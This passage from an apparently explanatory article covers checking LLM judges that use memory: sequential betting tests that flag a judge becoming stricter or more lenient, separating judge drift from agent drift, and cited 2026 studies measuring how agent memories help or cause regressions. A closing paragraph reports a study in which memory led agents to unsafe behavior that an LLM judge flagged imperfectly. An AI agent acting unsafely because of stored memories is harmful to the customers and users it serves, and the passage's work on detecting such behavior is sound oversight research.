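Scores run from 0 to 1, g_0 is the average gap at the start, and λ_i is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and a second version bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each e_i averages 1, so W_n is unlikely to ever become large. If the judge keeps scoring lower than it used to, W_n grows. Scoring five qualities and testing each in two directions makes ten tests, so setting the alarm at W_n = 100 keeps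 the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%, however often the team checks the results.

An ordinary statistical test doesn't have this protection when someone repeats it after every new score. In Li's experiment, such a test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li's method detected a real change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 simulated streams when it used 200 labeled responses and scored one of them for every five new responses. The typical delay was about 500 new responses, or 100 checks. With 50 labeled responses and one check for every 20 new responses, it detected the change in only 7% of streams. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 streams with 200 labeled responses and one check for every five new responses.

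Too few checks can also lead a team to blame the agent for a change in the judge. When Li made the judge artificially stricter, the smaller setup wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 48 of 60 streams, because the alarm for the agent went off long before the one for the judge. More checks, or a longer wait before deciding, mostly solved this.

Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, even if the product has also become worse. The team should therefore recheck the agent after fixing the judge. Li's experiments used single responses, which take far less computation to score than long agent traces.

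As in any other test of a judge with memory, the labeled traces must stay out of the memory.

### Checking the memory

Rerunning the judge on old traces can show that its judgments have changed, but not whether the model or the memory caused the change. To find out, developers can also run a copy of the judge without the memory on the same traces. If the copy also flags more of them than it used to, the model has probably changed, whereas an increase only in the judge with memory makes the memory the likely cause.

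Comparing the judge with the copy also helps measure what the memory contributes. Suppose both grade 200 labeled traces, and the memory corrects 14 wrong verdicts but makes 8 right ones wrong. The judge's accuracy rises by three percentage points, but that figure doesn't show the eight new mistakes. If most of them involve customers with several orders, the team knows which memories to inspect first.

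Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, made this comparison for agents, using two rates:

```
gain       = P(success with memory | failure without memory)
regression = P(failure with memory | success without memory)
```

As with replay, the comparison needs a control. Re-running the agents without memory turned 9.7% of their earlier successes into failures. With a memory of short lessons, the rate was 6.5%. This might have looked like harm from the memory if the agents had not also been re-run without it.

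An LLM examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times without memory, and traced 52% of them to a memory that the agent had followed. The most common problem was a wrong lesson, but agents also misused correct lessons or applied them to the wrong kind of task.

The remedy links each lesson to the run it came from, so that the agent can check the original when a lesson is unclear, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another. Average scores rose from 87.0 with the lessons alone to 90.2 with the links, and regression fell to 4.5%. A refund judge could also check a stored rule against the original trace. The shop would then have a reason to keep traces longer than its privacy policy may allow.

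A team can also test a memory before storing it. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) compares an assistant's responses with and without a proposed memory in three situations, one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it would be a mistake. For a rule about mixed-up orders, these might be a customer with two orders, a customer with one, and a customer who deliberately returns both items. The method matched people's decisions about what to store 75.2% of the time, only slightly better than the 72.2% that storing everything would have achieved, so it can't yet replace human review.

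People should also check the differences between the judge and its memory-free copy. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used an LLM judge to compare 855 pairs of agent responses, with and without memory, and flag unsafe behavior that memory had caused. The judge found nearly all the cases that people had identified, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were correct.
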